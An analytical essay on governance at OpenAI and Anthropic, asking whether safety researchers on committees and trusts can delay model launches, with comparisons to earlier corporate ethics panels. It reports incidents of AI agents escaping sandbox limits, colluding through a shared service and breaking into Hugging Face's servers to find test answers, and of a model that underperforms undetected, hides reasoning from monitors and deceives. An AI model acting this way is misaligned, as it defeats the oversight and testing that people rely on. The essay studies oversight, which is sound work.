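The Foundation's board chooses the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation board's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or issue new shares that carry a vote on directors. These powers depend on a special class of stock, which the Foundation's board may give up. The company's board supervises the business, including its chief executive. Christiano votes on the Foundation board's decisions and the safety committee's, but can only speak on matters before the company's board.

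Three of the five probable committee members are also directors of the company. On safety questions they must disregard shareholders' returns, and they take annual training on the difference between their two roles from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is, according to Not For Private Gain, a major OpenAI customer. None of this shows that the three defer to management, and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. But Kolter and Christiano need the support of at least one of the three to win a committee vote.

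If the full board can overrule the committee, six directors could reverse a halt in a vote of all 11. Even a unanimous committee would need one ally among the other six directors, who include Altman. If the committee had split three to two, the three who wanted the halt would need three more votes. Altman gave up his seat on the committee, but he could still vote on a dispute that reached the board unless he recused himself.

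### What Kolter has revealed

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He said its concerns ranged from stolen model weights (the files that make up a trained model) to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

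Six months later, on 12 May 2026, he had to answer at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He testified about the two formal requests and the other delays, and said the committee had met no pushback. This gives reason to doubt that his earlier refusal meant the committee had never intervened, but it is unclear from his testimony whether the delays came before or after the interview.

This testimony is the best evidence that a safety seat has influenced OpenAI's launches. A witness with direct knowledge said under oath that the committee had delayed the release of models. He was not neutral, since he was describing his own work and OpenAI stood to benefit in that case from showing that its nonprofit had real control. But Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to expose any exaggeration.

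Much remains unknown, including how long the delays lasted and what OpenAI did with the time. A delay could mean a week waiting for a missing chart or two months fixing a dangerous flaw. Kolter's remark about pushback is also ambiguous. Management may have complied because it accepted the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for things management didn't mind giving. A case in which executives objected and the committee overruled them would be much stronger evidence of its power.

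Kolter twice spoke of requesting delays, while the memorandum allows the committee to require them. His wording may just be polite. Executives who know a committee can halt a launch have good reason to grant its requests, so it may never have to order a delay.

On the same day, Taylor, who chairs both boards, confirmed that the Foundation had no staff working on AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This worried Not For Private Gain, because the Foundation's committee is supposed to check the company's safety work. But Taylor was answering a question about research and may not have been thinking of the committee. More tellingly, the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and had announced none whose job was to support the committee.

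All the delays Kolter described happened before 12 May 2026, so his testimony cannot settle what the committee did about GPT-6 Astra.

### The break-ins and GPT-6 Astra

By coincidence, 12 May was also the day OpenAI's agents first left a message for one another inside a software service the company used for training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned the service into a message board, shared ways of getting online and, in early July, overloaded the service until it failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it without understanding what the messages meant, and hacking tests resumed within days. The agents then found another way to get online and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for answers to the tests.

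The power to halt a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. A committee that oversees development, though, might have insisted on monitoring such internal tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system, which had not been running on those tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

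It is unknown whether the committee had asked about monitoring before July, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know their significance. If that information did not reach the security leaders, it may well not have reached part-time directors either. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in and announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation.

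Emergencies now require a faster response than a committee of five directors with other jobs can give. Under OpenAI's new rules, employees who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The committee can still check that the rules are strict enough, that employees follow them and that nobody restarts a paused run too soon.

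GPT-6 Astra, a different model, was not involved in the break-ins. OpenAI determined on 7 August that it might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that the model's safeguards were sufficient. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical.

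OpenAI's posts of 18 and 26 August and 1 and 3 September, on the training pause, the break-ins and the launch, do not mention the SSC. They use "we", which could mean the safety staff, the executives, the committee or all of them. Since the committee has an approval right, it should have reviewed the release. It may have demanded some of the safeguards the posts describe, or it may have approved the model without changes. The posts are poor evidence for any of these possibilities, because OpenAI wrote them for customers and security specialists, who mostly want to know what the model can do.

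The published test results show what a well-informed member could have asked about. Some were very encouraging. OpenAI built a test in which a model could cheat on an impossible task by attacking the surrounding computer systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

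But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This weakens the good results, because a model that can hide its reasoning may also be able to hide that it recognises a test. A specialist would see that, but a director from banking or law might well miss it.

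The UK AI Security Institute's report of 28 September on the model's unsanctioned attacks in simulations supports that caution. OpenAI had already amended its system card on 9 September, six days after the launch, to acknowledge that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment also on 9 September, so he joined the committee too late to vote on the release, and nothing connects him with the amendment.

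Not For Private Gain also raised a procedural objection. OpenAI had intended to update its framework before any model reached Critical, because the existing version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. It had not done so when it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating. The company had strengthened its safeguards over the preceding weeks, but it was writing the standard while judging whether the model met it. If the committee still has to approve the framework, as OpenAI promised in 2024, it had a clear opportunity to object.

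### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson added that the model had been due in October and was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

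When Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", he was contrasting OpenAI with governments, not its executives with its directors. Neither report mentions the committee. The researchers' concerns don't rule out a role for it, because company leaders would have had to bring it the same test results that worried the researchers.

At least four explanations fit the public evidence. The committee may have refused to approve the model. Executives may have expected a refusal and decided not to ask. The safety staff may have persuaded the executives without help from directors. Or the executives may have decided a launch would look reckless, since OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models the week before and its president was about to attend a White House meeting on AI. More than one of these could be true.

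The decision was costly, which makes the last explanation less convincing on its own. OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. But worried executives could have made such a decision as easily as a firm committee.

The possibility that executives expected a refusal is especially hard to investigate, because a strong veto is rarely used and so leaves little record. *Veto Bargaining* (2000), by the political scientist Charles Cameron, similarly argues that American presidents veto few bills, but Congress writes many with the threat of a veto in mind.

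Some invented numbers show how this might work at an AI company. Suppose management values an October launch at 10 points and choosing to wait until December at 6. If management proposes October and the committee blocks the launch until December, the result is worth only 4, because of the embarrassment and wasted preparation. If *q* is the chance that the committee would object, proposing October is worth an average of 10(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 10 − 6*q*. Management should propose October only if that exceeds 6, so *q* must be below two-thirds.

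| Chance that the committee would object | Average value of proposing October | What management does | Chance of a recorded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Proposes October | 0% |
| 30% | 8.2 | Proposes October | 30% |
| 60% | 6.4 | Proposes October | 60% |
| 90% | 4.6 | Waits until December | 0% |

The strictest committee moved the launch by two months and the most permissive one changed nothing, yet neither raised an objection, so counting vetoes would be a bad way to measure the SSC's influence. The example assumes that executives can predict how the committee will vote, which would be harder just after a new member had joined. Christiano had been a member for only 19 days when OpenAI announced its decision.

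The same reasoning could excuse a useless committee, since its defenders can always credit it with invisible deterrence. Anyone who claims that deterrence worked on GPT-6.1 Astra should be able to cite evidence, such as a message in which an executive worries about the committee's reaction, or an earlier objection that made the threat believable. Kolter's two formal requests are some evidence that the threat was believable, but they are not enough to show that deterrence worked in this case.

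Even proof that the committee stopped the model would not show that the researchers on it had influence. Nakasone, whose background is in cyber warfare, might have objected to a model that exceeds its instructions even without Kolter or Christiano there. To credit either researcher, one would need to know who raised the concern, what the other members thought beforehand and whether the argument changed their minds.

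According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 from GPT-6.1 Astra's base model while fixing the problems. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision to withhold GPT-6.1. The committee's part in that launch is also unclear. It may have set conditions in September that the new model then met, which would make the two decisions a good example of a committee improving a product. Executives may equally have set the conditions themselves.

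### Records that would settle it

OpenAI almost certainly has documents that would distinguish between these explanations. The most useful ones would show the order in which people acted.

| Record | What it could show about GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|
| The dates on which management planned the launch, dropped the plan and first briefed the SSC | Whether management had already decided before the committee saw the results |
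| The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's reply | Whether staff persuaded the executives, or the executives first rejected their advice |
| The committee's requests, conditions and votes, with names | Whether it asked for a delay, and whether Kolter or Christiano made the difference |
| Executives' messages about how the committee might react | Whether they held the model back because they expected a refusal |
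| The approval contract and the September 2024 resolution | Whether the company needed the committee's consent, and whether the full board could overrule it |
| The conditions for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, and who wrote them | Whether the committee changed the next model as well as the date |

Some of these documents are sensitive. A description of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help attackers, and members might speak less freely if they expected their remarks to be published. But OpenAI could publish the contract and the resolution without revealing anything about a model. It could also report each year how many launches the committee reviewed, how often it asked for a delay and how long the delays lasted. Kolter has already given some of this information in open court.

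Not For Private Gain has asked for much of this information. It wants OpenAI to disclose when the committee required safeguards or delayed models, what staff and money the committee has, and what it knew before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's memorandum with California requires the company to report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and the campaign argued that the first report should include these details. The memorandum does not require the reports to mention the committee.

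California's officials are better placed than the public to find this out. OpenAI must give the state a copy of the approval contract, so they can check whether the committee's consent is required. They can also meet senior company executives every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the memorandum doesn't provide for regular meetings with the SSC. To find out who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, the attorney general's office could start by asking Kolter, preferably without the company's executives present.

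## Does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust give researchers a say?

Anthropic's trustees can only choose most of the directors, who could then halt a launch, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt one itself. A researcher on the trust therefore has to work through the directors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees, but none of the four in office in October 2026 came from AI safety research, nor did any of the directors the trust is known to have chosen.

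### How the trust works

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this arrangement is poorly suited to AI because the worst effects may fall on the general public, who, unlike customers and employees, cannot bargain with the company. It compared the problem to factory pollution and to the risks banks create for the whole financial system. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not solve this problem, because the public still cannot replace the directors.

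The trust is supposed to fill that gap. Its main features are these:

1. Anthropic created a special kind of share, Class T stock, which only the trust holds.
2. Class T stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. The plan was for one of five at first, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four.
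3. The trust has places for five trustees. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees now elect their own successors.
4. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served since the beginning.
5. The company must warn the trust before it takes certain steps that could greatly change the business.
6. Trustees advise the company's leaders and can ask for information.

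The right to information could be the most useful of these to a researcher. Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. A trustee worried about a model's behaviour in tests could therefore ask for the results. The company can refuse requests for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

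John Morley is a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three worked for Anthropic on the trust's design, so they explain its purpose well but are not neutral. They wrote that the founders wanted to commit the company to safety while still letting investors profit, because the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The lawyers tried to make the trustees independent without cutting them off from the company. Trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee, but they need not take the advice. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they answer regularly to their colleagues, and one who becomes a nuisance could be gone within months without anyone having to justify a dismissal.

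The lawyers also wrote that if trustees neglect their duties, the company can go to court, as can groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Trustees might need to resist these same parties. The lawyers' account mentions no similar right for the public, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two state attorneys general.

Anthropic expected the trust to involve itself in rare decisions with very high stakes, not in ordinary business. One example was whether the company's leaders had an incentive to test a model for catastrophic risks rather than rush to release it before competitors. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

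### The early argument about shareholders

From the start, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe. Morley and colleagues presented it as protection for shareholders and as a way to correct an untested design. The required majority would increase over time, as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

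In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety commitments, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* on LessWrong. He objected that Anthropic had not disclosed how large a supermajority of shareholders was needed to override the trust. If a few big investors could assemble one, the trustees could act only as long as those investors allowed it. Billy Perrigo reported part of an answer in Time that month, in *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, held no voting shares and so could not count towards the supermajority. This made an override harder, but outsiders still could not tell how difficult it would be.

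More than two years later, the terms were still hard to establish. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out the rights of each class of share. The pseudonymous writer found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the override mechanism must be in the trust agreement. When the post appeared on 7 October 2026, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which the writer thought might oblige the trust to choose directors in particular ways.

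The trust was probably never "powerless". Shareholders need a large majority to override it, which takes time and attracts attention, and the trust's directors keep their votes in the meantime. But shareholders might never need to use the override. Trustees who know that investors could abolish their powers have a reason to choose directors investors can tolerate, just as executives may drop a launch they expect a safety committee to block.

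### What the share offering changed

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It priced them at $83 each on 18 November, with trading due to begin on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on 20 November and totalled 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion at that price.

Anthropic had to describe its governance to prospective investors, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, disclosed that the seven co-founders would receive a single share, called Class F, before the sale closed. The share would carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, kept that arrangement. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders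 as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

| Class of share | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total while Class F exists | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including on directors the trust does not choose | No |
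| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders can keep this control after giving away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. He also reported that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. If the seven founders fulfilled their pledges and sold no other shares, they would together own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the general votes.

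The founders can decide how to cast their Class F votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, those votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A shareholders split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal while the founders are deadlocked, the founders' 50.1% also splits 60 to 40, and the result is the same as if the outside shareholders had voted alone.

Class F does not let the founders elect or remove the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described in September as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

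Stein-Perlman had feared that investors would use the failsafe to remove the trust's powers because it cost them money. Investors now have much less chance of winning a general vote, because the founders can outvote them. The company's leaders and staff, whose work the trust's directors are supposed to oversee, are now best placed to overrule the trust. This change is reassuring if the greatest danger is pressure from Wall Street, but it helps much less if the founders themselves misjudge a model.

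The founders will eventually lose their majority. Lichtenberg reported that Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their jointly owned company for 90 days, while the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms that end in different years. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer could replace only some of the directors each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once Class F is gone. The trust could therefore be much more powerful in 15 years than it is today, so it matters who the trustees are by then.

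### Who sits on the board

On 7 October 2026, six weeks before the shares began trading, loops listed six directors and one empty seat.

| Director | Background | Who filled the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president; chairs the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Preferred shareholders |
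| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | The trust, by elimination |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | Formerly Jay Kreps, a software executive | The trust |

Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, but no other seat was available. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumed he had a conflict of interest. In late October, Reuters described Hastings as the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. The founders' share now carries a majority of the votes on the seats the trust does not fill.

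Because the trust alone elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. An arrangement meant to make directors independent of management has let a senior executive help oversee nominations, although the trust still has the final choice for its own seats.

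### Who would win a dispute over a launch?

On the day the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who could say no if Anthropic's commercial interests conflicted with its mission. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) had described the trust as able to stop the company's decisions, but it could stop a launch only if the trust's directors acted. Anthropic stated in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

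Directors chosen by the trust might not automatically get a vote on releasing a model, even if they think its safety tests are inadequate. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether safeguards were sufficient. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but under an arrangement like that, directors who objected to a release would have to intervene on their own initiative.

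If they did, a majority of the board could order the chief executive to wait, and could dismiss him if he refused. The empty seat matters a great deal because the chief executive could break ties under the certificate that loops examined, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The table assumes that this rule still applies and that the other three directors all favour the launch.

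| Trust-elected directors who oppose the launch | With the seat empty | With the seat filled |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3 to 3, and the chief executive decides | 4 to 3 against, so the launch stops |
| All but one | 4 to 2 in favour | 4 to 3 in favour |

The trust's directors therefore form a majority only if all four seats are filled and all four directors agree. With one seat empty, they could not stop a launch the chief executive wanted unless one of the three other directors joined them. The trust left Kreps's seat vacant for more than four months while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

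If the founders lost a vote 4 to 3, they could not replace the four directors themselves, because only the trust can remove them. They could ask the trustees to do it. They could also try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, if Mowshowitz is right about the terms. That would probably take longer than a one-month launch delay, so the directors might well win a short dispute. They would find it much harder to maintain a year-long ban against founders determined to lift it.

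Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they now also hold stock that can count in some disputes. They might not side with the founders, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and a safety researcher may be more alarmed by a bad test result than a director who runs a drug company would be. The need for employees' support could protect the trust as well as threaten it, because the founders would have to convince the people who built and tested the model that the directors were wrong.

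Outside shareholders could sell their shares or sue. Delaware law gives directors of a PBC considerable protection if they make an informed decision and have no personal interest in the result, so shareholders would struggle to win a case over a launch that the board had delayed for good reasons. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis compared PBCs with Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's generous offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company, because they had a duty to its shareholders. Directors of a PBC can consider more than the price, and the same freedom would help them give up the revenue from a dangerous model.

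It does not oblige them to do so. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in the same report that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Going public has made it easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit with the public purpose. In an unlisted Delaware PBC, they need 2% of the shares to sue, a stake worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A group of worried researchers could afford that, though the law's protection for directors would make it hard for them to win too.

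The founders may also be the cautious ones. If they wanted to delay a model and investors objected, Class F would help them hold out. Dario Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and a founder who thinks AI could kill billions of people has reasons to be careful that an ordinary chief executive lacks. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He also reported that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Directors who wanted to stop that work would be opposing the plan Anthropic had just presented to investors, and the founders would probably be against them.

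### The trustees

Two of the first five trustees, Christiano and Jason Matheny, had a background in the risks of advanced AI. Matheny, the head of RAND, had earlier founded CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner worked. The other three were Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl, of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

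Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left four months later for his government job. People who know enough about AI risk to be valuable trustees are often in demand for jobs that are incompatible with advising a company. Christiano left before the trust's first director, Kreps, joined the board in May 2024, so he may have helped with the search but could not, as a trustee, judge how Kreps performed. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, left the board at about the same time.

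By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. He served alongside Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist. One seat was empty. In its prospectus, Anthropic described trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees covered the last three subjects well, but none was known for expertise in AI safety.

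The vacant trustee seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Kahn reported that he left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee only since January. In 2025 he had co-led the expert group whose report on advanced AI helped shape SB 53, the California law that now applies to Anthropic. In little more than a year, he went from advising a government on regulating companies like Anthropic, to helping choose the company's directors, to working for its management.

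Cuéllar's move to Anthropic shows a gap in the trust's protection against financial interest. Trustees own no equity while serving, but one who hopes to join the company next year has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic in the hope of a job. He may have impressed the executives he was advising, and he may do more good inside the company than he did as a trustee. Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest by making trustees wait two years before taking a job there. That might discourage a few good candidates, but outsiders could trust the remaining ones more.

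His departure was also badly timed. It left the trust with three of its five trustees until Stubbs joined in October. During those months, when the trust was also one director short, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation and prepared to give its founders a majority of general votes, the largest change in its governance since 2023. Three attentive trustees can still do the job, and one of them was Bernanke, but a trustee with doubts about the founders' share would have had fewer potential allies and less help reading a long, difficult set of documents.

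### Good judgement or technical expertise?

When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it said it wanted trustees with expertise in many areas who were independent of its managers and investors. One good argument for this is that trustees mainly choose directors, and someone can judge people very well without knowing how to train a model. Bernanke spent years studying how banking crises spread and then had to deal with one. Unlike most AI researchers, he knows from experience how institutions behave when experts disagree and a decision cannot wait.

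Independence can also conflict with expertise. AI safety is a small field, and many of its leading researchers have worked with Anthropic's founders. Before he became a trustee, Christiano had co-written influential papers with three of the seven founders, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Tom Brown. That probably helped him understand the company, but it also meant he risked disappointing old friends if he opposed them. An astrophysicist in his sixties with a secure post at Harvard has less to lose by annoying the founders.

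OpenAI's 2023 crisis gives the same argument some support. The directors' main mistakes were in how they handled the dismissal, not in judging a technical result. Hastings, who led a large listed company for decades, would probably have foreseen some of those problems. Narasimhan's industry is also relevant, because drug companies have to show a regulator that a product is safe before selling it.

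Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stein-Perlman's complaint is about the trust's power, but Mowshowitz expects it to run the company eventually and doubts instead that it has the right people for AI safety. A board good at ordinary governance would notice false accounts, a chief executive who lied to it, or a safety team that had lost its budget, but it might not notice that a model had behaved well only because it recognised a test.

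Anthropic employs many people who could explain this to the directors. But they work for the executives whose plans the board has to judge, and a director without technical training has trouble telling a thorough answer from a confident one. The problem is worst on the safety and risk committee, because neither Liddell nor Narasimhan is an AI specialist. OpenAI's equivalent committee has two specialists, Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic could partly solve the problem without changing the board by hiring independent technical advisers for the committee.

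A safety researcher in Kreps's old seat would help mostly by persuading the other directors. Suppose again that the three directors not chosen by the trust favour a launch. The researcher's vote can stop it only if Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all oppose it too. If each has an independent 30% chance of opposing it, the chance that all three do is 2.7%. If the researcher's explanation of the test results raises each director's chance to 60%, the chance that all three oppose it rises to 21.6%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the researcher would need to be good at explaining things to businesspeople. The choice between expertise and broad judgement also seems partly a false one, because the trust has four directors to choose and could pick three for their judgement and one for technical knowledge.

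### What the trust has changed

The trust's appointments are the clearest evidence that it has used its power. Popular AI quoted Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that the trust had appointed Narasimhan to the board. Outsiders cannot tell whether management would have chosen differently, because Anthropic does not publish lists of candidates. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are all senior figures whom an ordinary company preparing to go public would have gladly recruited. The trust would have shown its independence more clearly by choosing someone management would not have picked.

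The terms of the founders' share could provide better evidence. The share expires once too few founders remain, and it follows the public's votes when the founders disagree. Trustees who cared about accountability might have asked for these limits on the founders' power, but so might the company's lawyers or its bankers, who had to sell the shares. A draft of the terms from before the trustees saw it, together with their comments, would show whether the trust influenced the terms.

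Until documents like that are public, the trust gives Anthropic more credibility than its known record supports. The company told prospective investors about the trust on the first page of the prospectus. In the announcement about Bernanke, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Bernanke's formal power is to help choose the board members who oversee the people who review new models, but a reader could easily take that description to mean that he reviews the models himself. He and his fellow trustees can improve on this without changing the rules, by filling their vacant seat with someone who has spent a career studying how AI systems fail.

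## What happened to outside experts on other boards and ethics panels?

Between 2016 and 2019, Google, DeepMind Health and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, each had a panel of outside experts to examine its plans. None of these experts could vote on a product, so they had less formal power than the members of OpenAI's SSC. But DeepMind Health's reviewers and Axon's board members could speak publicly, so outsiders can compare their advice with what each company did next. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for company directors, so the best evidence on directors comes from studies of many boards.

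### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April. The council could advise Google but not stop a project. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the eight members would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns.

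MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that Google hoped the council would help it avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble. Within a week, the council had caused a press scandal and employee protests. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, withdrew, and Mobile World Live reported that he did not consider the council the "right forum" for the issues. The Star's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) described an employee campaign against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees objected to her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google then added a note to its original announcement, saying that the council could not work as intended and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

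The council closed before anyone could learn whether Google would have followed its advice. Employees appear to have influenced Google much more than the experts did, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. The council also did little for Google's reputation. A company that appoints well-known experts to gain credibility can fail if its own staff think it has chosen the wrong ones.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

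DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, began working with the Royal Free hospital group in London in 2015. DeepMind built Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when test results suggest a sudden kidney injury. The hospital gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. In July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law by doing so.

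DeepMind expected people to distrust a Google company that handled medical records, so it appointed nine unpaid reviewers when it launched DeepMind Health in February 2016. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel, wrote in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that the reviewers could see anything except confidential patient data. They signed no confidentiality agreement, had a budget to commission their own investigations and could publish whatever they liked. Their only real obligation was to write a public report every year, and DeepMind Health had no say over its contents.

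They used this freedom to hire a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the building that housed its data, and they published the firm's full report, including a few minor failings. They also paid a lawyer they chose themselves to assess DeepMind's agreement with the hospital. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. This conclusion favored DeepMind, which was paying, but the regulator agreed that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf.

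A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked how the company had responded to its first report. DeepMind Health had published its contracts with two more hospital groups, as the panel had advised, and had set up a group of patients and carers to comment on its work. The panel thought the company's dealings with the public had changed most. This change is hard to credit entirely to the panel, because the regulator was investigating at the same time, and DeepMind publicly admitted after the regulator's ruling that it should have been more accountable to patients.

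The reviewers' influence is clearer in the case of the security flaws. They commissioned the audit that found the flaws, and DeepMind Health then limited how often a user could try to log in and planned several other changes. The improvement was small, but nobody has suggested a reason for it other than the audit.

The reviewers' expertise had limits. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reported that one of them, the investor Eileen Burbidge, told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. The panel's report the following year said that Streams did not use AI. A reviewer who misunderstands a product can reassure the public about the wrong thing, which is a reason to put specialists like Kolter on such panels.

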